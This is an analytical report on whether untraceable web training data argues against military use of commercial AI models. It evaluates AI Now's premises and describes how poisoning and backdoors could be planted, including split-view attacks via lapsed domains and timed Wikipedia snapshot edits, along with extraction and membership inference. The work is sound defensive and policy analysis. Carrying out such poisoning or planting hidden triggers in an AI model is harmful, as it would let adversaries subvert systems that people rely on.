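# Untraceable Web Training Data as an Argument Against Military Use of Commercial AI Models

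## What the argument says about commercial AI models in military use

Companies train AI models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini largely on text and images that they gather automatically from the public internet. Nobody could read all of this data, and for most of it nobody has a record of who made it or who has altered it since. Armed forces now use these models for office work and for planning attacks. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, argue that the untraceable training data is a reason to keep commercial models out of military surveillance and targeting. An enemy could plant material in the data that makes a model misbehave at a chosen moment, and the personal information in the data could help a government or its adversary find and follow people.

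The argument concerns foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, such as translation and writing code. Training a text model starts with web-scale data. Software splits the text into short pieces, and the model predicts each next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct piece slightly more likely. After trillions of pieces, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. What it learned from its sources is spread across the weights, and nobody can trace a single weight to a particular web page.

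The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers that people have written. People also compare pairs of the model's answers, and a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. The people who do this work are often contractors. A developer may fine-tune a military version again on military documents, but that version starts from a model that has already been through all the earlier training.

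ISTAR stands for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, the military work of finding and tracking people and objects. One familiar example of ISTAR equipment is the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can watch an area for hours and also strike. But much of the work is done at desks by analysts, who read intercepted messages, match a telephone to a name, and decide which few of a thousand reports deserve attention. Language models fit most easily into that desk work.

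### How armed forces use commercial models now

Anthropic's Claude has gone furthest into targeting. In 2024 the software company Palantir announced that it would offer US intelligence agencies its Maven Smart System with Claude and Amazon's cloud services. The military supplies Maven with data such as satellite imagery, munitions loads and troop capabilities, according to Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War*. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, US planners used Claude to simulate battles and for intelligence assessments, including target identification, according to The Soufan Center (2026), which cited sources of *The Wall Street Journal*. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* on the operation adds that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using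 the system. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that by August the Department of Defense had confirmed that it used Claude through Maven for targeting decisions.

Most military use is more ordinary. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes staff drafting documents with GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial models, which had 1.5 million users in June 2026. In September, it had more than 2 million in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August, ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). In February, Claude was the only frontier model on classified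 networks, according to *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (Fattahi, 2026), but Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted every model available for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. By September, officials were deploying "military-tuned" frontier models and expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 4 March, but *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Arms Control Today, 2026) makes clear that this resulted from the contract dispute, not from any finding about Claude's training data.

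### The argument, premise by premise

The argument predates these deployments. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker set it out in *Mind the Gap* (October 2024). Sarah Myers West is Khlaaf's colleague at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. Khlaaf came to AI from safety engineering in nuclear systems and aviation, where builders have to justify a system for a stated purpose before anyone may rely on it, and the paper applies that requirement to language models. The paper interleaves two lines of reasoning, which this report separates and numbers below because they are easier to judge apart.

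Strand A is about sabotage.

- A1. Military and safety-critical systems need traceability. Developers must track and document everything that goes into the system, so that the buyer knows nobody has compromised any part of its development.
- A2. Commercial foundation models lack traceability. Nobody can follow the web data back to its sources, or account for all the people who collected, labelled and scored it.
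- A3. Adversaries can exploit this. They can poison the data by placing material where a developer will collect it, and they can plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular input (the trigger) arrives.
- A4. No known defence reliably stops such attacks, and an attacker may be able to bypass whatever fine-tuning or guardrails the military adds.
- A5. Therefore nobody can give these models the level of assurance that military deployment requires.

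Strand B is about personal data.

- B1. Companies train commercial models on personal information about civilians, which they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers.
- B2. That information has intelligence value, so a model trained on it can contribute to surveillance and to target lists.
- B3. Adversaries can draw the information out of a model by querying it, without access to the weights or the training data.
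- B4. No method reliably removes personal information from a trained model or prevents its exposure.
- B5. Therefore controls on computing power, on weights or on the sale of data do not stop commercial models from spreading ISTAR capabilities.

The workers in strand A deserve as much attention as the web pages. Someone who prepares training data can do damage just by changing the order in which the model receives it (a "data-ordering" attack). A "model-spinning" attack makes the model slant whatever it writes about one chosen name or subject. Someone a contractor pays to score answers can give high marks to bad ones, deliberately or through carelessness. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that debates about keeping a "human in the loop" concern the officer who approves a machine's recommendation. Those debates leave out the people who shaped the model long before the officer used it.

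For B3, the paper relies on attacks that need only a model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given item was in the training data. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce memorised text or images. An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour by training a second model on its answers. B4 rests partly on a weakness in machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing one record's influence from a trained model. An attacker who compares the model before and after the deletion can sometimes reconstruct the deleted record.

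Part of the danger in Strand B comes from adversaries querying a commercial model that is on public sale. They can do that whether or not the Department of Defense buys the same model, so refusing to buy it does not reduce that danger. Buying it does add other risks. The military may use what the model absorbed about people, and adversaries could try to extract anything the military adds in fine-tuning.

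Khlaaf and colleagues conclude from the two strands of the argument that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI systems, and people's personal data, from commercial foundation models. They are also tentative elsewhere in the paper, writing that it "may be impossible" to secure such models to a military standard. The AI Now Institute dropped this caution in its website summary, writing that separate military systems "will be necessary". The paper's wording is the version to test because it allows for the possibility that some commercial model is acceptable for some military use.

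Its five recommendations to policymakers are also hedged. Policymakers should treat personal information in training data as a national security risk, using existing data-protection rules as a precedent. They should require traceability and established secure development practices for any military AI system. Before turning to models that only the military uses, they should find out whether anyone can build such models without commercial sources, whether the results would be more accurate, and whether the models would protect sensitive intelligence. They should restrict the flow of citizens' personal data and of models trained on it, since the US executive order of February 2024 on bulk sensitive data covers the data but not the models. Finally, to protect rights at home, they should limit the purposes for which agencies may collect and share data. This would make it harder for a government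 to buy data from brokers that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect, train a model on it, and automate decisions about its own citizens.

None of the five is a ban on commercial models, but the traceability mandate could amount to one if no commercial developer can meet it.

### What AI Now added in 2025 and 2026

Khlaaf and West returned to the subject in April 2025 with a broader criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and stripped it of its meaning, which they call "safety revisionism", and that companies now in effect decide how much risk the public must accept from military AI. In their view, democratic institutions should answer the question "How safe is safe enough?"

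The paper discusses provenance only briefly. It repeats that military use of foundation models opens new routes of attack through the supply chain, attributes this to the lack of separation between commercial and military models, and cites much of the same attack research as *Mind the Gap*. Its main contribution to strand A is a clearer account of what assurance means. Khlaaf and West defend the traditional meaning of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one operating environment. They compare it with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. A commercial model's scores on general tests therefore cannot show that it is acceptably safe for a particular military use. By the same reasoning, a general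 finding that commercial models are insecure cannot show that they are unsafe for every application, although Khlaaf and West do not draw this conclusion.

The AI Now Institute has sometimes gone further than either paper. In an introductory post to its work on military AI, it complained of growing secrecy about the data behind base models and saw strong evidence for a moratorium on military uses of AI until someone can supply sufficient assurance. Such a moratorium would cover much more than commercial models trained on web data.

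In 2026 Khlaaf restated strand B in a different form, in remarks to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* (reproduced by The Living Library). Khlaaf argued that training data scraped from the web or bought from brokers enables "dual-use" capabilities for state monitoring. A model can combine separate datasets, and an official can then query it for inferences about whole populations. This can do harm even if nobody extracts a memorised address, because the model needs only to have learned statistical associations between kinds of people and kinds of behaviour. Khlaaf warns that these associations are often prejudiced and can falsely implicate someone.

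Under contracts that The Intercept examined in September 2026, AI companies were to forecast the risks of their own future products for the Department of Defense. Khlaaf called reliance on such self-reporting a conflict of interest. The objection also applies to the provenance of training data, because a buyer who cannot inspect the data has to rely on the seller's account of what it contains.

Otherwise, the emphasis has moved away from training data. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026), a visual project published in July with a group that monitors civilian casualties, focuses on flawed technology in targeting. When Democracy Now! interviewed Khlaaf about it in August, the interviewer asked about autonomous weapons and about Russian and Chinese propaganda designed to skew language models. Khlaaf answered only the part about autonomous weapons. In the institute's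 list of recent press appearances, the entries on military AI up to 1 December 2026 concern reliability and accountability, and none of the summaries discusses where training data comes from.

### Claims that stand apart from provenance

The same people make several objections to military AI, often in one paragraph, so it helps to know which objections the provenance argument does not depend on.

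Accuracy is the most prominent. In a 2026 statement on the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI, Khlaaf said that generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy", and is unlikely to cope with situations outside its training data. In the August interview the range was 30 to 60 per cent. Neither statement links the figure to a named model, task or test, and models have improved so quickly since 2024 that a buyer can learn little from a figure without those details. A buyer can measure accuracy by testing the model on the work it is meant to do, but good results would not answer strand A, because a model with a well-made backdoor performs normally until the trigger appears.

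Khlaaf often cites a case in which Israeli forces used language models to translate intercepted Arabic messages. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that a model once mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list until a human caught the mistake. Nobody planted that error, and a complete record of the training data would not have prevented it. The strike on a school in Minab in the first days of the Iran war, which Khlaaf said caused 160 civilian casualties, is an even less clear case because, according to Khlaaf, it remains unknown whether AI played any part.

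*Mind the Gap* also cites Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems that contributed to targeting in Gaza. Gospel reportedly selects buildings and other physical targets; Lavender marks people, and its database at one point held 37,000 potential targets, according to Vision of Humanity. Neither is a foundation model, as Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge. Israeli military technology units largely developed such systems themselves, according to Ynetnews' *Anthropic’s Claude AI used by US military in Iran strike*. The two systems show what can happen when a military uses fallible predictions from personal data to select targets, but they are not evidence about whether commercial models trained on web data can be trusted. If anything, they are a warning that a system a military builds for itself can have the same faults.

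The remaining claim, which takes up much of *Mind the Gap*, is that US officials focused on the risk that AI would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and so relied on controls that do not cover ISTAR. The paper mainly criticizes a 2023 executive order that set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reader can think the worry about such weapons is entirely justified and still accept every premise of strands A and B.

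### From a possible attack to a missing assurance

Most of the premises are empirical. For a given model, a buyer can investigate whether the developer can document its data and labour (A2), how much poisoning costs and how likely it is to succeed (A3), and how well defences work (A4). The buyer can also investigate whether the model contains personal data, how easily someone could extract it and how well attempts to remove it work (B1, B3 and B4). A1, by contrast, is a claim about what military buyers require, so one has to check it against the purchasing rules.

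*Mind the Gap* supports some of these premises better than others. For poisoning, it cites published experiments on real web datasets. There is now some sign that hostile material is arriving in practice. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from a pro-Kremlin network in Common Crawl, a widely used web archive, and further signs that models had absorbed them. However, those pages are propaganda, which is very different from a backdoor with a trigger. For "sleeper agents" in commercial models, the paper cites a repository on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. This shows that someone can make such a model, but not that a commercial developer has released one. A4 has the weakest support. The works cited for the claim that defences have failed deal largely with misleading inputs to a finished model, known as jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are a serious problem for a military system,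 but they would be just as serious if the developer could trace every page of the training data.

Strand B is similarly weak at B2. One of its examples is a pair of camera glasses that identified strangers. A face-recognition service found web pages about the person, and a language model inferred a name and a job from those pages. Another example is a contractor's product that writes targeting reports from open-source intelligence. In both cases the model works on information supplied at the time of use, so both products would still function if a developer removed every personal detail from the training data. A Just Security article on foreign intelligence surveillance gives better support. It explains that language models apply knowledge from their training to intercepted messages that older tools could read only in isolation.

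The step to A5 needs more support than any of the premises. It moves from the claim that an attack is possible and nobody can rule it out to the conclusion that nobody can assure the system. Whether that follows depends on what assurance requires. *Mind the Gap* refers to a guarantee that no aspect of the development pipeline is compromised, and one unexplained web page is enough for a model to fail that standard. Six months later, Khlaaf and West use a less strict standard, in which the aim of safety is freedom from intolerable risk and engineers reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A system can meet this standard even if an attack on it remains possible.

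Four things have to happen before a backdoor in training data does harm. Someone must get the material into the data that this developer uses; call the probability p₁. The hidden behaviour must survive the developer's filtering and later training (p₂). The trigger must reach the model inside the military system (p₃). And the bad output must get past the people and checks around the model and cause damage (p₄). If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the risk is

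p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Demonstrating that poisoning is possible shows that p₁ and p₂ are above zero for some model. Because provenance records are missing, nobody can use them to show that p₁ is low. Neither fact determines p₃ or p₄, which depend on how the military builds and uses the system. An assurance argument could in principle still work with a high p₁ if it relied on the other terms.

Khlaaf and colleagues could give a good reply, although they do not spell it out. Engineers usually estimate such probabilities from tests, on the assumption that failures turn up more or less at random. If 10,000 representative inputs produce no failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on inputs of that sort is below 3 in 10,000. But an enemy does not pick inputs at random, and the clean result puts no limit on what happens when the model receives a trigger that the testers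 never tried. An attacker who has planted a backdoor will also work to deliver the trigger, so ordinary traffic is a poor guide to p₃. The inference is therefore stronger than it first looks, but it is still not general, because some military systems give an enemy many ways to put text in front of the model and others give hardly any.

### One model, two proposed uses

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. An air force wants to buy a closed commercial model, which the vendor will install on the force's classified network. Staff will send the model text and receive text back, but they cannot inspect its weights. The vendor's one-paragraph description of the training data lists public web pages, licensed material, and examples and ratings from contractors. The air force is considering two uses for the model.

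In the maintenance use, the model summarises mechanics' records of their work on aircraft and points out recurring faults. An engineer reads each summary alongside the original records and decides whether the aircraft may fly.

In the intercept use, the model summarises messages in several languages that the force has intercepted abroad, and it suggests people to watch. An analyst approves or rejects each suggestion. If the analyst approves, the force collects more of that person's communications, and the person may later appear on a target list.

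The model, its training data and its vendor are the same in both cases, so p₁ and p₂ are also the same. The trigger is harder to deliver through maintenance records, because an attacker needs help from a mechanic, or perhaps from a parts supplier whose fault descriptions staff paste into the file. With intercepts, the attacker only has to send a message that the air force will collect. Mistakes are also harder to catch with intercepts. An engineer who doubts a maintenance summary can inspect the aircraft, but an analyst who rechecks the people the model suggested will probably never look at someone it left out. An enemy with an agent to protect would consider the attack worthwhile if it kept that one name off the list.

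Strand B barely applies to the maintenance use, where the personal data is limited to mechanics' names and signatures, but it applies fully to the intercepts. The model may have learned facts, rumours or prejudices about the people in the messages, or about people like them, and the analyst cannot tell which parts of a suggestion came from the intercepted text and which from the training data. The force's contract with the vendor may do little to protect those people. The University of Oxford (2026) noted in an expert comment on the real agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that neither prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals.

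## Finding out what a model was trained on

The air force in the example has one paragraph about its model's training data. Whether that is enough depends on what the air force could learn from a fuller record. Khlaaf and colleagues took the term "traceability" from safety-critical engineering, where traceability requires more than knowing where the parts came from.

### What traceability means in an aircraft

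Aviation authorities generally approve airborne software using DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software by the worst result of a failure, from level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. At level A, the developer starts with requirements for the whole system, such as that the landing gear must stay down while the aircraft is on the ground. It uses these to write requirements for the software, then more detailed requirements that a programmer can work from, and then the code. The developer records how all of these connect, and links each requirement to its tests and their results.

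A reviewer can follow the links from a requirement to the code that carries it out and the test that the code passed, or from a line of code back to the requirement that called for it. Engineers also measure which code ran during the tests and have to account for any that did not. Someone who hid an extra function in the software would risk leaving code that no requirement explains.

Nobody can build this chain for a language model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that people can work out the behaviour of components such as training scripts by reading them, but can't do this with trained weights. There was also no requirement that called for any particular web page in the training data. A provenance record shows where the material came from and who handled it, so a developer could have a perfect record for every page and still be unable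 to say why the model answers as it does.

The traceability in premise A1 is closer to provenance than to the DO-178C chain. Khlaaf and colleagues connect the two ideas by treating training data as the model's specification, so that a buyer who does not know the data does not know what the model was built to do. The comparison only partly works, because a requirement states what a system should do, whereas developers work hard to stop models from repeating what is on the web. Complete provenance would satisfy premise A1 as Khlaaf and colleagues define traceability. However, DO-178C also gives an aviation authority a way to find a function that nobody asked for, which complete provenance would not give a military buyer.

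DO-178C also allows for missing records, because manufacturers often reuse old or off-the-shelf software. The developer can reconstruct documents by reverse engineering, or offer a history of trouble-free service in similar conditions as part of the evidence. So even in aviation, missing records do not automatically rule software out. But trouble-free service is no better than clean test results as evidence against a backdoor.

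The Department of Defense set itself a looser standard in February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI. The department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* describes the "traceable" principle as requiring relevant staff to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and its development, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation". The explicit mention of data sources supports A1. But "appropriate" leaves much to judgement, and a "source" might be a single page, a whole web archive or the company that sold the data.

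The department has since moved that announcement to a historical collection, with a warning that some contents may be outdated. The principles still have some standing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes "Responsible AI" as the department's approach to putting them into practice. The report also notes that the department's January 2026 strategy emphasises speed and makes "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying a model.

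### What a usable record would hold

A buyer who wanted to investigate possible sabotage would need the following entries for the training data.

| Entry | What the buyer could do with it | How the developer can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Look for sites that an adversary controls | Software deletes duplicate pages and keeps only one address |
| Capture date | Find out who ran the site at that time | The crawler or data supplier does not pass the date on |
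| Content hash, a short code that changes if the text changes | Check that the text is still what the developer collected | Cleaning alters the text and nobody computes a new hash |
| Licence | See which terms covered the material | Someone repackages the dataset and drops the terms |
| Filtering steps | Judge which hostile pages would have got through | Engineers change the settings without saving the old ones |
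| Synthetic data, and the model that made it | Investigate that model's training data too | Web pages written by AI carry no label |
| Annotators and contractors | Find out who could have influenced the scores | A contractor delivers the scores without the workers' identities |

The addresses, dates and hashes of web pages are easier to get than the phrase "untraceable web data" suggests. The web archive Common Crawl stores them with each page it captures, so a developer who starts from the archive only needs to keep them. A developer who buys a ready-made collection depends on what its supplier kept. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a supplier can change how it cleans or deduplicates data without telling anyone, and the developer won't notice the change in the training set without a record of the source's state at the time. A change to the rules that route data through the developer's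 own software can also alter the mixture of training data.

When people label or rank a model's answers, the record needs to include the version of the instructions they had, who was in the pool of workers, and how their disagreements were settled, because all three affect the result. To investigate a suspected saboteur, the developer would need every score that person gave, which it won't have if a contractor delivered only the final rankings. The pool may also include users, because developers can train models on their conversations and ratings.

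A buyer who had the complete dataset still could not retrain the model and check that its weights matched the vendor's, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, nobody can repeat a training run and get a bit-for-bit identical model. Linking the dataset to the weights would take evidence from the training run itself, such as signed logs.

The best measurements of how records get lost come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit the datasets AI developers use. In their first audit, in 2023, Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent of them and had error rates above 50 per cent in how they categorised licences. A later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive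 licences, yet more than 80 per cent of the source content in the widely used ones carried restrictions on commercial use. The record of those restrictions was lost as people repackaged the material.

Between those two audits, the group published *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of 14,000 web domains behind three large training collections. In a single year, website owners blocked AI crawlers from about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, one of the collections, and from at least 28 per cent of the text in its most important and actively maintained sources. Nobody can tell whether a developer had permission to collect a page without knowing when the developer collected it.

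These audits examined copyright and consent in public datasets, so they do not measure how well a company such as Google keeps its internal files. They do show that records are poor for material many developers share. People got licences wrong about half the time, even though licences matter to lawyers. The same people are unlikely to have kept better notes on something no court has asked about, such as who owned a website on the day it was captured.

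### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of companies and the latest edition of a survey that began in 2023. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its main model. Twelve indicators concern how the company acquired its data. Five more cover the data's size, its languages, its subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for an outsider to replicate the data. The table gives the scores of four companies whose models the US military has used, with IBM for comparison.

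| Developer | Model scored | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | | 31% | 15% |

OpenAI's score of 8 per cent means it met one indicator out of twelve. The companies have since replaced these models, and a military customer may get information under contract that the public does not. Still, the trend was towards less disclosure. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Companies that release a model's weights for anyone to download do not necessarily disclose much about its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release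 weights, and each scored 20 per cent on data properties.

IBM's score shows that a company can sell a web-trained model and still document its data. But full marks do not require the record described in the first table. The index covers only the five largest sources for each kind of data, so a planted page could be in a source it leaves out. A company can also earn some points by stating that a supplier has the information and that a contract prevents disclosure. The labour indicators cover workers' instructions, pay, location and legal protections, but not whether anyone vetted the workers or could find all the scores that one worker gave.

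Two laws now require some disclosure from almost every large developer. California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI made available to the state's residents. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), the copy of the law in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, lists twelve topics that a developer's "high-level summary" of its training data must cover. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, any cleaning, whether the data includes personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers do not have to list individual web pages or name the model that produced the synthetic data.

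The published summaries are similarly vague. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems under broad headings such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. A buyer cannot tell from it what went into a particular model. xAI is challenging even this limited disclosure in court, arguing that the law compels speech and threatens its trade secrets. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for the company. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

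The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, large developers must list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. A buyer could search this list for known propaganda sites, but it would omit most of the scraped domains and would not show which pages the developer took.

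Both laws make an exception for the military. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. AB 2013 exempts systems built for those purposes and available only to a federal entity. Both laws still cover a commercial model that the public can also use, so a military buyer can read the public summary of the base model. If the vendor makes a version only for the armed forces, California does not require a public account of the extra training. The buyer will have to get that account from the vendor, unless the buyer supplied the data.

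### Models with published training data

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, goes much further than either law requires. It publishes the training data, code and weights for its OLMo language models. In 2025 Liu and colleagues added OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longer stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. For the largest model then available, the tool searched about 4.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in a few seconds.

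This disproves any claim that web-scale data is too large to document. But OLMoTrace does not show why a model gave an answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of the output, since the model may have learned the same thing from many other pages in different words. The tool also finds nothing when the model has combined or paraphrased its sources. Finally, it needs an output to trace, and an investigator who has never seen a backdoor in action has no suspicious output to give it.

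Publishing a dataset makes it trustworthy only if people inspect it and know what to look for. LAION-5B, for example, is a public collection of five billion image and text samples released in 2022. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023. By then developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators, and nobody could list them all. Illegal images are also much easier to recognise than a backdoor, which may be ordinary-looking text containing an odd phrase.

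Outsiders could find the material in LAION-5B only because the dataset was open. If an intelligence service learned that an adversary had planted pages on a certain website, anyone using an OLMo model could search its training data for them the same day. The user of a closed model would have to ask the vendor and trust the answer. Being able to search the data is a real advantage after such a warning, but it gives little assurance when users don't know what to look for.

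### Unknowable, unrecorded or secret

A fact about a model's training data may be missing from the record because nobody could have known it, because the developer could have recorded it but did not, or because the developer has it on file and will not share it. AI Now's premise A2, that commercial models lack traceability, does not distinguish between these cases, which lead to different decisions for a buyer.

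Nobody can establish who wrote most anonymous forum posts, or whether a person or a machine wrote them. This is true of OLMo's published data and any commercial model's data, and it would be true if an armed force trained its own model on web text. If assurance requires a known author for every page, it rules out all of these models, and the objection is to web data in general rather than to commercial models.

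Other facts could have been traced, but the developer kept no record of them, such as the web addresses it deleted along with duplicates, the filter settings it overwrote, and the identities of a subcontractor's workers. These gaps give A2 its strongest support. They usually can't be filled for an existing model, but the developer could avoid them in the next one.

Secrecy is the weakest support for A2. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from publishing details of their training data, and xAI has argued in court that even a partial account could help its rivals choose what to collect. Both are reasons to withhold records, which suggests that the companies have them. A vendor with such records could show them to an inspector with a security clearance.

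Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is unable to identify its training data or unwilling to. In a copyright suit in California, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, over a span of 17 years, as material it had used to train its AI. The judge said that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If the judge's suspicion is right, Meta either could not find the rest in its records or did not want to. A zero in the transparency index is ambiguous in the same way.

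Khlaaf and colleagues' strong conclusion that nobody can assure these models holds only if facts that matter to security are unknowable or unrecorded. Authorship is often unknowable, but an investigator can still find out who controlled a site if the address and date survive. The premise that training data cannot be traced even this far is false for OLMo and, judging by IBM's disclosures, too sweeping for commercial models in general. For the models that the US military mostly uses, the public evidence shows that outsiders cannot trace the data, but it does not show that the developers cannot.

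The premise is stronger for labour. No law or index requires a record detailed enough to trace a bad score to the person who gave it, and OLMo's open release does not identify everyone who rated an answer in the datasets it reuses.

### Filling in the air force's record

The vendor in the example also sells its model to the public, so the air force can add to the one-paragraph description for free. If the vendor does business in California, its summary there should give the collection period and state whether the data includes personal information or synthetic text. If it sells in Europe, the air force can get the list of the largest web domains. The air force still will not have capture dates, hashes, filter settings or the names of the companies that employed the raters. It should ask the vendor for each of these and note whether the vendor refuses to share it or says it never kept it.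 The air force can negotiate over a refusal. If the vendor never kept the information, the air force has to rely on other evidence or choose another model.

For the maintenance summaries, the air force might reasonably accept many of these blanks, since an engineer checks every summary. The intercepts call for more persistence, starting with the languages involved. Websites in a language with few speakers online are small and likely to fall outside the top tenth of domains, so the European list will be least informative where the air force has most reason to worry. The raters are a similar concern, because people who can judge answers in a less common language often live where it is spoken, and some may be within reach of the security service whose messages the air force is intercepting. The air force should ask where the vendor's contractors found raters for those languages, and whether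 the vendor can still identify the scores each one gave.

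## Estimating how easily the training data could be poisoned

The air force's record of the training data will have gaps even after the vendor has answered every question, so the air force cannot use it to show that nobody planted anything. It can still estimate how much of the training data an attacker would have had to control to poison the model. The gaps would hardly matter if that were a tenth of the web, but if it were only a few hundred pages, one unexplained website could be enough.

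Since 2023, published estimates of how much poisoned text an attacker needs have moved towards a few hundred pages. But the experiments behind them used small models and simple behaviours, and most began with the poison already in the training data. An estimate for a real model has to combine these results with research on how outsiders get text into a dataset.

### Getting material into a dataset

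Khlaaf and colleagues base their claim that adversaries can poison web data on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which was published at a security conference in 2024. They quote its description of attacks "that guarantee malicious examples will appear in web-scale datasets". That guarantee depends on two habits of the people who compile datasets.

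Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and copyright law makes it risky. Developers download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then, some website owners have let their domain names lapse. Anyone can buy a lapsed domain and put a different picture at the old address, so a developer may then download a picture that the dataset's compiler never saw. Carlini and colleagues call this "split-view" poisoning. In 2022 they checked ten such datasets and found that lapsed domains accounted for between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

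The researchers bought some of the domains and counted requests, without serving any images, to see whether anyone would have received altered pictures. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. The model misidentified the picture they had chosen in 60 per cent of trials.

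The other habit concerns websites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia discourages developers from crawling its live pages and offers them regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, and a malicious edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot for good. From the edit histories, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison, and the highest estimate was 25.3 per cent. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

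The keepers of six of the image datasets have since responded by publishing a hash for each picture, which the most popular download tool can check. But three large collections that came out after the first version of the paper have no hashes. Carlini and colleagues also advised Wikipedia to copy articles in random order, or to hold each snapshot back until editors had reviewed recent changes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the lapsed-domain attack and found none.

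The guarantee that Khlaaf and colleagues quote is therefore narrower than it sounds, covering only lists of web addresses and predictable snapshots. Language models learn mostly from archives such as Common Crawl, which store the text itself, so an attacker has no later download to exploit. These archives also have no editors to remove bad text and no trusted earlier copy to compare it with.

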